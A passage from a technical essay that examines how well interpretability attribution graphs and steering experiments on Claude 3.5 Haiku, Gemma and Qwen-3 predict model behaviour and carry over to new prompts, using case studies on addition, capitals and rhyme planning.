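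If the transcoder learned B but the underlying model doesn't use it, B would still switch off when A is lost, but the real MLPs after the range would produce almost the same outputs as before, and C and X would hardly change. If C and X do fall, the model's own layers have responded to the loss of A much as the graph predicted.

This test can mislead because A often has its own direct edges to C and X, so part of their fall may come directly from A. The range also has to end before the layers where B writes, or the precomputed outputs will keep the change in B from reaching C.

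Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and unaffected by these artifacts. This argument is good for groups that reach the output through later layers, like the Dallas features, but weaker for a group such as "say Austin", which acts on the output directly. If the steered range extends to the last layer, the change in the score of "Austin" again follows mostly by arithmetic from the steering.

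### The acronym, addition and Dallas circuits

For the acronym "DAG" in 18L, Ameisen and colleagues reversed each group in turn (a factor of −1) and measured the total activation of the other groups as a fraction of its original value. Reversing the features for a word reduced the activation of the group for saying its initial. Activation of the "say DA_" group fell when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the diagram predicts.

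Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" (a factor of −1) had only a minor effect on the score of "DAG", although both look like steps toward the answer. Steering "say _A" at a factor of −5 did have an effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small size of the "say _A" group and partly to its position, since it influences the answer through "say DA_". The weak effect at −1 would also be expected if the model could produce the answer mostly without the group.

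Another acronym test used the layer range to check a more specific prediction. According to the graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing these features to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as they extended the range toward the last layer, because this would freeze the later groups. A prediction about the whole curve is less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that the score will fall somewhere.

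On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but affected the other group much less. This fits a diagram with two parallel routes.

The addition test, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also showed parallel routes. In the diagram for 36+59, one route works out the last digit and others work out the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the "_6" features suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the size routes mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number suppressed the size routes and left the last-digit route alone.

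The diagram correctly predicted which part of the answer would go wrong, but not what would replace it. The answer 98 could be explained by the model losing the 6 and adding the 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology.

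For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features with a negative factor. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. The fall in "Texas" after they suppressed "Dallas" may have followed automatically from the direct arrow between the two groups, so the changes in the model's output are better evidence for the diagram.

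Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento", which is even stronger evidence. A model can stop answering "Austin" for many reasons, including general disruption, but a disrupted model is unlikely to answer with the capital of the state whose features the researchers inserted. Replacements also worked with features for places that aren't US states, though some needed a larger injection. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that those features fit the circuit less naturally.

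The swap shows that later layers can turn a state and a request for its capital into the right city. It doesn't show how much the unaltered model relied on this process. The diagram also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and even if that shortcut had supplied most of the original answer, the swap would still work if the inserted features were strong enough to overcome it.

### What the analyst can choose

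Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't move a feature to another group after a test failed, but they left other choices open.

Steering a whole group at once can hide which of its features matter. If only one feature in a group of six affects the answer, suppressing all six gives the same result as suppressing that one, so the test appears to support including the other five. Steering the features separately, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the "Analytics" features, can show which ones affect the answer.

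The result of a steering test also depends on the steering factor, the number by which a group's activations are multiplied. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors ad hoc and say that they often had to go below zero to change the output, which produces activations that never occur naturally. Suppose, as an invented example, that "Austin" leads "Houston" by 2.5 points, of which a group contributes 0.5 directly. Counting only that direct contribution, a factor of zero still leaves "Austin" ahead by 2 points, and the factor must go below −4 before "Houston" overtakes it.

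| Factor | Group's contribution | Lead of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| −5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Steering the group at −5 changes the answer to "Houston", although the group supplied only a fifth of the original answer's lead. A successful test at −5 therefore shows that the group pushes in the expected direction, but not that the model's answer depended on the group.

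Ameisen and colleagues defend the large factors. They suspect that the features do play the roles in the diagram, but that the experiments capture those roles incompletely. Constrained patching is one obvious cause, since it stops at the end of the range. Missing features are probably another. If the steered features carry a share $f$ of the model's information about Texas, and error nodes or ungrouped features carry the rest, then removing the steered features leaves the rest in place. To cancel all of it, the factor has to satisfy

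$$fM + (1-f) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad M = -\frac{1-f}{f}$$

A group that carries half of the information needs a factor of −1 to cancel the rest, and a group that carries a sixth needs −5. So a large factor could mean that the group is a small part of the right component, or that it has little to do with the answer and the researcher steered hard enough to change the answer anyway. To help tell these cases apart, researchers can steer random features by the same factor, matching the group in number and layers, like the controls in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. Reporting the smallest factor that changes the answer would also help.

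The same problem arises when researchers insert features. Ameisen and colleagues often set the inserted features well above their typical activations, so a swap can succeed at a strength the model never produces on its own.

The remaining choice is the layer range. For each group in the acronym test, Ameisen and colleagues used the range with the largest effect on the answer. Some choice is unavoidable because a badly placed range hides a real effect, but taking the best of many attempts favors accidental effects. If each of ten ranges had an independent 5% chance of producing a convincing result by accident, at least one would do so 40% of the time. Neighboring ranges overlap, so the actual chance is probably lower. Choosing the range from the graph beforehand, or picking the best range for each random control in the same way, would address this problem.

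### Planned words in Qwen-3

Most published steering tests cover one prompt at a time on models from 2024 or earlier. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on many prompts. Their transcoders each covered one layer, which avoided counting an effect twice.

One task had prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only if the model expects to say "accountant" after it. The diagram for the 14-billion-parameter model shows "accountant" features activating features for saying "an". To test this across the dataset, the researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least 5 of its 10 top activating texts.

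Setting these features to zero, without using a negative factor, was enough to make the models less likely to choose the correct article when it was "an". Where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance on "an". Neither change had much effect on prompts where the correct article was "a". Zeroing random features sometimes hurt performance, but boosting random features didn't improve it.

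Hanna and Ameisen then tested the arrow between the boxes, which ordinary steering tends to confirm without testing it separately. The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, without going through the features for saying an article. So they repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, which blocks any effect that passes through them. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them lowered performance as often as it raised it. Most of the benefit of the boost therefore seems to pass through other features, as the diagram shows.

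Their experiment on rhyming couplets shows that an intervention can succeed even when the narrative is wrong. At the end of a couplet's first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and those for another couplet's rhyme by 7, factors found by manual search. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without steering. Someone who checked only the last word might conclude that the model had planned the whole line around the new rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do with "rabbit".

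Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the models had built the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme. If they had, the new line should have made that rhyme more likely than the original line did. With steering still on, the models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. The rhyme features influenced the last word, but there was little sign that they shaped the words before it.

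### How well graphs predict interventions in general

The case studies test arrows that researchers picked out. The rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and actual effect comes from a broader check, in which Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They used the same range of layers for every feature, from its own layer to two layers later, so they could not choose a factor or the best range for each one.

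The figure still needs careful interpretation because the range was arbitrary and some of the agreement must come from direct effects that the method nearly guarantees. Influence also has no sign, so the researchers compared only the sizes of the effects, and a feature that suppressed its target could score as well as one that activated it.

*DifFRACT* (2026) runs a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text, using single-layer transcoders. In each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time from the original model, and compared the effects on the other 29 with the graph's predictions. They used the original model because the effects of perturbing the local replacement model would match the graph by definition.

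The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that trace an image feature and 0.55 for those that trace a text feature, with individual graphs ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. The graphs predicted the strongest effects well, but pairs with similar weak or middling influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects. If the same is true of language models, researchers can trust the thick arrows in a diagram more than they can trust that what was pruned was too weak to keep.

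Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in 18L and in its local replacement model, then compared the effects at each later layer. They pushed the residual stream at one token along a feature's encoder vector or in a random direction, or they changed an earlier feature. One layer after the push, the cosine similarity between the effects in the two models was about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, where predicting no change would give 1.

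These figures are consistent, because if two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, however well their sizes match. Most of the error at this distance therefore comes from direction. Farther along, the direction gets gradually worse, and the size of the change can be very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in size, since the real model rescales its residual stream after steering and the local replacement model does not.

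Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activations better, but the largest ones predicted the direction of changes slightly worse than smaller ones did and made larger errors in their size. Single-layer transcoders predicted similar directions, but their errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

This matters most for long chains. An explanation with several steps depends on changes passing through many layers, where the agreement is poor, although single arrows between neighboring layers have decent support. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with the success of their case studies. The analyst's choices may explain part of the gap. Steering a whole group strongly over the best range, and checking only whether other groups rise or fall, is a much easier test than predicting the size and direction of every change.

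### Which premises steering tests

Steering most directly tests "same route", one of the five premises behind a prediction from a diagram. This premise is that the underlying model reaches the answer by the same steps as the local replacement model. Downstream effects and changed outputs support it for the steps that the researchers steered, but frozen attention limits the test. In the acronym prompt, the word "National" probably matters by directing attention, and an experiment that fixes attention patterns can't confirm or refute that.

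*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also points out that the features come from the transcoder, while researchers measure the effect in the original model. A successful intervention shows that the model responds to a direction the transcoder supplied, but the model may rarely use that direction itself, especially when the researcher had to push far along it. Results at a factor of 0 are more convincing here because they only remove something the transcoder found on the prompt.

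Steering provides little evidence about whether the pruned features were safe to remove, because researchers steer the boxes they drew and not the features they left out. But having to steer a box by a factor of −5 hints that something outside it carries part of the same signal.

Steering a whole group of features shows whether its members together have the expected effect. It doesn't show whether the group would have the same effect with only some members active, as will often happen on a new prompt. Researchers could test whether the group acts as one unit by suppressing half of it at a time.

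Steering is a weak test of a feature's label. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one addition feature "sum ends in 5" and later found that it responds to a 6 and a 9. Under either label, suppressing the feature on 36+59 should disturb the final 5 of the answer, so the experiment can't show which label is right. Steering is more useful for a label such as "say Austin", which describes what the feature promotes, but even then it can't show which texts will activate the feature.

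A steering result also applies only to the prompt researchers tested. If Hanna and Ameisen had suppressed the planned word only on the "accountant" prompt, they would have concluded that Qwen-3 uses that word to choose the article. They repeated the experiment on other prompts and found that suppressing the planned word does almost nothing when the right article is "a".

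## Whether the description holds on other prompts

A description can predict what the model does on prompts that nobody has traced or steered only if part of it stays the same from prompt to prompt. That part could be the features, the connections between them, or only the general explanation of what the circuit does.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku has no single feature for saying "during". Ameisen and colleagues tested twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and any individual feature fired on only some of them. The CLT's features became more specific as it grew.

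Requiring a feature to fire on all twelve texts is a strict test. A feature that fired on 90% of the texts where the model is about to say "during" would fire on all of twelve random ones only $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of the time, so a feature could fail the test and still be fairly general. But the trend with transcoder size suggests that strictness isn't the whole explanation, and that larger transcoders make the problem worse.

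An analyst who traced all twelve prompts could still draw a "say during" box in each diagram. The label would be right every time, because the features in each box do promote "during", but the boxes would contain different features. The same description would therefore fit all twelve prompts even though the graphs differed.

The result of a steering test doesn't carry over to other prompts either. Suppressing the "say during" box on one prompt might stop the model from saying "during". On another prompt, most of the features in that box may be inactive, and multiplying a zero activation by any factor still gives zero. The analyst would have to trace the new prompt and steer the box found there, which tests a different set of features.

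Labels that begin with "say" recur on other prompts almost automatically, so finding them again is weak evidence that the description holds. Whenever the model outputs "during", something must have raised that word's score, and any late features that did so will be labeled "say during". An analyst will therefore find such a box every time, unless the increase came entirely from attention heads or error nodes. A "Texas" box is not guaranteed in this way, so finding the intermediate step is stronger evidence. Automated annotation found the intermediate state or country on nearly all of the 100 two-step prompts in Gemma-2-2B.

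### Connections that hold on every prompt

Researchers can try to get away from single prompts by describing how features connect instead of which ones are active. The part of a virtual weight that runs only along the residual stream is the same on every prompt:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,\,t} \Big\rangle$$

Ameisen and colleagues call such weights global weights. A full table of them would be a wiring diagram of the CLT that holds for every input.

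The difficulty, as with the search for weakly active features, is interference. When the researchers listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in 18L, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Their correction, which multiplies each weight by statistics on how the two features fire together, comes in two versions. For a source feature $i$ and a target feature $j$, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

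$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average contribution of the source to the target over all tokens, counting only those on which the target fires. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

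$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

An invented sample of 1,000 tokens shows how the corrections work. The target fires on ten of them, with an activation of 1 each time.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activity while the target fires | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which fires only on other tokens | 3 | None | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 40 on all ten tokens | 0.04 | 4 |
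| C | 1 | 2 on five of the ten | 0.01 | 1 |
| D, which keeps the target silent | −5 | None | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove A, as intended. They also remove D, which has the largest weight, because D suppresses the target and so never fires alongside it.

The corrections also move B from last place to first. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same effect in real weights, where many extremely small virtual weights had a high TWERA. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on which features fire together and does more than filter out interference. B's high rank isn't necessarily an error, since B supplies most of the target's input on this text. But the ranking then reflects the sample of text as much as the CLT. An unusual prompt might activate A while the target is close to its threshold, and A would then matter even though the corrected list omits it.

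Still, for the game feature, TWERA kept the sensible connections at the top of the raw list, such as one with a feature for Ultimate Frisbee, and filtered out many unrelated ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for many specific kinds of harm feed into general "harmful requests" features, according to the global weights.

However, the researchers found global connections mostly hard to understand. Neither correction includes attention, which carries all information between words. Computing a weight through every attention head would help only if researchers also knew where each head attends, and it would still miss paths through several heads in a row.

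### Every sum of two numbers below 100

Ameisen and colleagues mapped a circuit for addition over its whole domain by running Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers between 0 and 99. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights among them. With this restriction, most of the connections made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed lookup-table features, which respond to combinations of the two, and these feed features for properties of the sum. A similar interactive map for 18L has 2,931 features.

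This map shows how much of one prompt's diagram applies to other prompts. The lookup box for 6 and 9 in the diagram for 36+59 is active on only 2% of the sums. But the general description, that lookup features combine the last digits and then activate features for the last digit of the sum, holds well beyond that one sum. Unlike the description of "during", it could easily have failed, because nothing forces the weights to follow this pattern.

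The map was possible partly because researchers can list every addition problem and record where each feature fires, which is also how they caught the feature mislabeled "sum ends in 5". Restricting the map to features that take part in addition also removes most interference without co-activation statistics, so suppressive features can stay on the map. Questions about capitals have these advantages to a lesser degree, because a researcher can list the cities but not all the ways of asking about them.

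The map also covers only part of addition, since all 10,000 prompts share one format and none are word problems or long columns of figures. It contains only direct paths through the residual stream. The evidence from the full set of prompts is about what features respond to and how they connect, but the evidence that the real model uses these routes comes from steering tests on a single sum, 36+59.

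Independent work supports the general picture. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons instead of CLT features, had already found that language models add by combining many rough rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and also found separate calculations, including one for the last digit, that the model combines at the end. Their description doesn't fit some of the CLT features, such as those for sums starting with particular digits, so researchers still disagree about the units of the calculation, though they agree on its outline.

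### The rhyme narrative in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, so outside researchers can't trace it on new prompts. Instead, they have used many prompts in open models to test one of the best-known claims about it, that it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line of a poem.

Hanna and Ameisen divide this narrative into two claims. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and that representation causes it to write the word. In backward planning, the representation also makes the model choose the words leading up to that word. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next either way, so this would be only forward planning.

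In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned the planning narrative into a test that a model can fail. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that promote a word the model has not yet written. They counted a case as planning only if suppressing these features early on changed the next word and at least one word on the way to the planned word, and removed the planned word from the output.

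Gemma-2-2B failed this test on the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used. It ended its second line with a rhyme, "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The pipeline can only find plans that the autoencoder's features capture, so a plan represented in some other way would look like improvisation.

The researchers then ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. The model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 were unclear, for instance because the supposedly planned word already appeared in the prompt or steering produced nonsense. In one clear case of planning, the model was writing code to sort a list of pairs by their second item. A feature for the digit 1, which the code needs later to pick out that item, was already active before the model wrote the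 comma leading to the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket and leave the rule out.

The researchers found no clear rule for when the model plans, and it sometimes switched between planning and not planning from one predicted word to the next. The model planned on 13 of the 24 classified tasks, so someone who traced one of those 13 and expected planning on all 24 would be wrong on 11. Here the transfer premise fails among similar prompts within one model.

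Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a "universal mechanism". They wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and used 85 per sound to compute a steering vector, the average difference in internal state between lines with one sound and lines with another. They then added this vector at one word in each of the remaining 20 lines. In nearly all the models, the steered couplets ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered ones ended in the original.

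This steering result alone doesn't establish that the models plan. In most of them, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, the word the next line has to rhyme with. Changing the model's representation of that word is similar to editing the first line. A model that doesn't plan, and uses that word only when it reaches the rhyme, would also switch to the new rhyme.

Their second test gives better evidence. They gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its final word, and asked the model to finish it. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which the model had originally ended with "trick". If the model had written the line to reach a particular rhyme, the line alone should still lead to that rhyme. In every model, the completions had the intended rhyme more often than chance.

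Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3 when they left the first line in place and kept the steering on. Their result and that of Maar and colleagues, who removed the first line, could both be right. The first line is a strong cue for the rhyme, so it could hide a slight bias in the second line's wording that would appear once the first line was removed. Neither result shows a small model composing a whole line around a chosen word.

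*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used simple classifiers to test where in the text a model represents the rhyme. The classifiers predicted the rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, where the "rabbit" features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models and in every size of Gemma-3, this worked better than predicting it from the state one word later.

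They then replaced the state at the line break with the state from a couplet that rhymed differently. In Gemma-3-27B this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% interval 48 to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although the rhyme could be read from the state at the line break. In those two models, only a replacement at the last word of the line worked. The main figures come from just five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, but the difference between models is large. A feature at the line break could therefore have a correct label, such as "rhymes with -ight", even if the model doesn't use the feature at that position.

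Hanna and Ameisen traced the rhyming word in up to 100 couplets for each of the larger Qwen-3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound from there. In a minority of couplets, the model also had active features for one particular upcoming word, such as a "say night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

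| Claim in the Claude narrative | Result in open models |
|---|---|
| The rhyme is represented at the line break | Readable in the largest models of three families (Ma and Rui) |
| Changing the rhyme information early changes the last word | Yes in nearly all of 23 models (Maar and colleagues), and in the larger Qwen-3 models (Hanna and Ameisen) |
| The model uses the information at the line break | Clearly only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B (Maar and colleagues), and only Gemma-3-27B of those tested by Ma and Rui |
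| The words before the rhyme are chosen to suit it | Above chance in 23 models (Maar and colleagues), little sign in Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen), and none in Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet (Nainani and colleagues) |

The narrative holds up less well as it becomes more specific. These studies mostly test it on other models, which is a harder test than trying other prompts on the same model, so a failure in Qwen-3 is not evidence against the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

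Planning found on one task doesn't always appear on similar tasks either. Hanna and Ameisen found it when Qwen-3 chose between "a" and "an" and between "is" and "are", but had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la". There, the features for the planned word responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender to help choose the article. They conclude that the models learn to plan task by task, starting with common tasks that matter most to their training, rather than using one general planning circuit.

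### Circuits merged from many graphs

Researchers can also trace many prompts and keep the features that recur, instead of checking one prompt's graph on others. Mao and colleagues did this for a system that gives a chatbot a memory across conversations. In its "write" stage, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In "manage", it decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact, and in "read" it answers from the store. For each stage and model, the researchers traced 200 prompts that the model handled correctly and reduced the graphs to between 50 and 200 recurring features. They then removed the ten most important features while running the model on the held-out 30% of prompts.

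In Qwen-3 4B, removing ten features from the "write" circuit lowered the probability of the model's own next token by about 70 percentage points more than removing ten random features. These features therefore matter beyond the prompts on which the researchers found them. In the 8B model, the difference was 22 points, and it rose to 36 when they removed 100 features. Larger models seem to spread the computation over more features, so a circuit of a fixed size covers less of it.

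No feature was common to all twelve "during" prompts, but one feature in the 8B model appeared in 45 of 60 held-out "write" graphs. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Each of Mao and colleagues' stages has a fixed template, so the held-out prompts differ in the facts they mention but not in form. Some of the circuitry also carried over to a second memory system with different prompts, which is better evidence that this circuitry doesn't depend on the wording.

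*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also reports a stable core of shared features, in this case for graphs that trace a concept inside the model. (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives an overlap of about 0.9 as well, but that figure compares graphs at neighboring layers for the same prompt, so it doesn't measure agreement between prompts.)

The features that remain after merging tend to have general functions. Mao and colleagues copied the activations of ten shared late-layer features from one prompt into an unrelated one. This changed the model's prediction in 110 of 200 cases within the same stage. The prediction never changed to the source prompt's answer, so the shared features carry something the model needs other than the answer itself.

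A merged circuit therefore keeps nearly the opposite features from a published diagram. The diagram of the Dallas prompt shows Texas and Austin and leaves out features that every question needs. A circuit merged over fifty states would keep those shared features and drop Texas, which matters for only one of the fifty. To predict an answer on a new prompt, an analyst needs both the shared features and a rule for finding the new prompt's counterpart to Texas.

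### An experiment that separates the steps

None of these studies shows how much predictive power a graph loses at each step of simplification. An experiment could measure this by using successive versions of the same graph to make predictions for new prompts.

A researcher traces one prompt, such as the Dallas question, and keeps four versions of the graph: the full graph, the pruned graph, the pruned graph with its features grouped, and the labels and arrows alone. The researcher then uses each version to predict the score of a given answer on a set of held-out prompts, before running the underlying model on them.

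For the first three versions, software records how active the traced features are on the new prompt and scales each edge in proportion, so an edge doubles if its feature is twice as active as before. In the grouped version, each box has only one number, the total activation of its members. For the last version, a person or a language model reads the new prompt, decides from the labels which boxes should be active, and follows the arrows.

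The earlier pruning example can illustrate the result. On the traced prompt, features P, Q, R and S contribute +5, +3, −1 and +1 to a score, each with an activation of 1. Pruning keeps P and Q, and the analyst puts them in one box, which contributes 8 at a total activation of 2, or 4 per unit of activation. On a new prompt, P is off, Q and S are unchanged, and R is twice as active. A fifth feature, inactive on the traced prompt, subtracts 1, so the true score is $3 - 2 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

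| Version | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Pruned graph | 3 | 2 |
| Grouped graph | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 |
| Labels alone | 8 | 7 |

The reader of the labels predicts 8 because the new prompt fits the box's label, which suggests that the box is as active as before. In this example, what the graph itself misses adds one point of error, pruning and grouping add one point each, and labeling adds four. Errors on a single prompt could also cancel, as they nearly did when pruning removed R and S, so the researcher would have to average over many prompts.

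The held-out prompts should include rewordings of the original question, the same question about other cities, questions of the same form about another subject, and questions in a new form. Edges between positions are easy to reuse when only a name changes. They are harder to reuse when the rest of the sentence changes, because the researcher has to decide which new position corresponds to which old one. The experiment would measure this difficulty too.

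Only the last version makes its reader guess which boxes are active, which puts it at a disadvantage. The researcher could add a version that shows the reader each box's true activity. The gap between the two would show how much of the error comes from labels that mislead about when a box fires.

A test on other prompts would also need a baseline in which people predict the model's answers without the diagram. Anyone who knows geography would predict that the model answers "Sacramento" for Oakland, so someone who predicts this from the labels may not have needed them. The most informative prompts are those on which the model answers wrongly or unexpectedly, because general knowledge doesn't help predict those answers.

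### Coarse accounts and vague ones

In the table, the errors grow at each step, but they need not. On a prompt about Oakland, the Texas features are probably off, so even the full Dallas graph is of little use. But someone with only the labels can reason that a California group should take their place. On the optimistic view, coarse accounts generalize better because they ignore accidental detail, such as which "during" features happened to fire. The addition circuit fits this view, as does the finding, mentioned by Hanna and Ameisen, that circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma-2-2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model.

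On a pessimistic view, coarse accounts hold on new prompts because almost no result would contradict them. "The model plans its rhymes" holds in 23 models if steering the word to be rhymed is enough to show planning, but in far fewer if the model has to use the rhyme at the line break. Each study used its own definition, and the broad claim could fit all of their results.

The experiment can separate these views if it rewards precise predictions. Each reader would give probabilities for all the possible answers rather than choose one, and the researcher would score the surprise, $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the reader gave to the model's actual answer. A vague account that gives equal probability to all 50 state capitals is never wrong if the answer is always one of them, but its surprise is 5.6 bits every time. A sharper account puts 90% on one capital and spreads the rest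 over the other 49. If that capital is the answer nine times in ten, the average surprise is only about 1 bit, even though the account is sometimes badly wrong.

The researcher would also give some readers an incorrect diagram, such as one in which the model goes straight from city to capital without representing the state. If the optimistic view is correct, readers with the real labels should do better than the full graph on distant prompts, and better than readers with the incorrect diagram. If the pessimistic view is correct, the two groups of readers should do about equally well, because both would rely on what they already know about capitals and language models.
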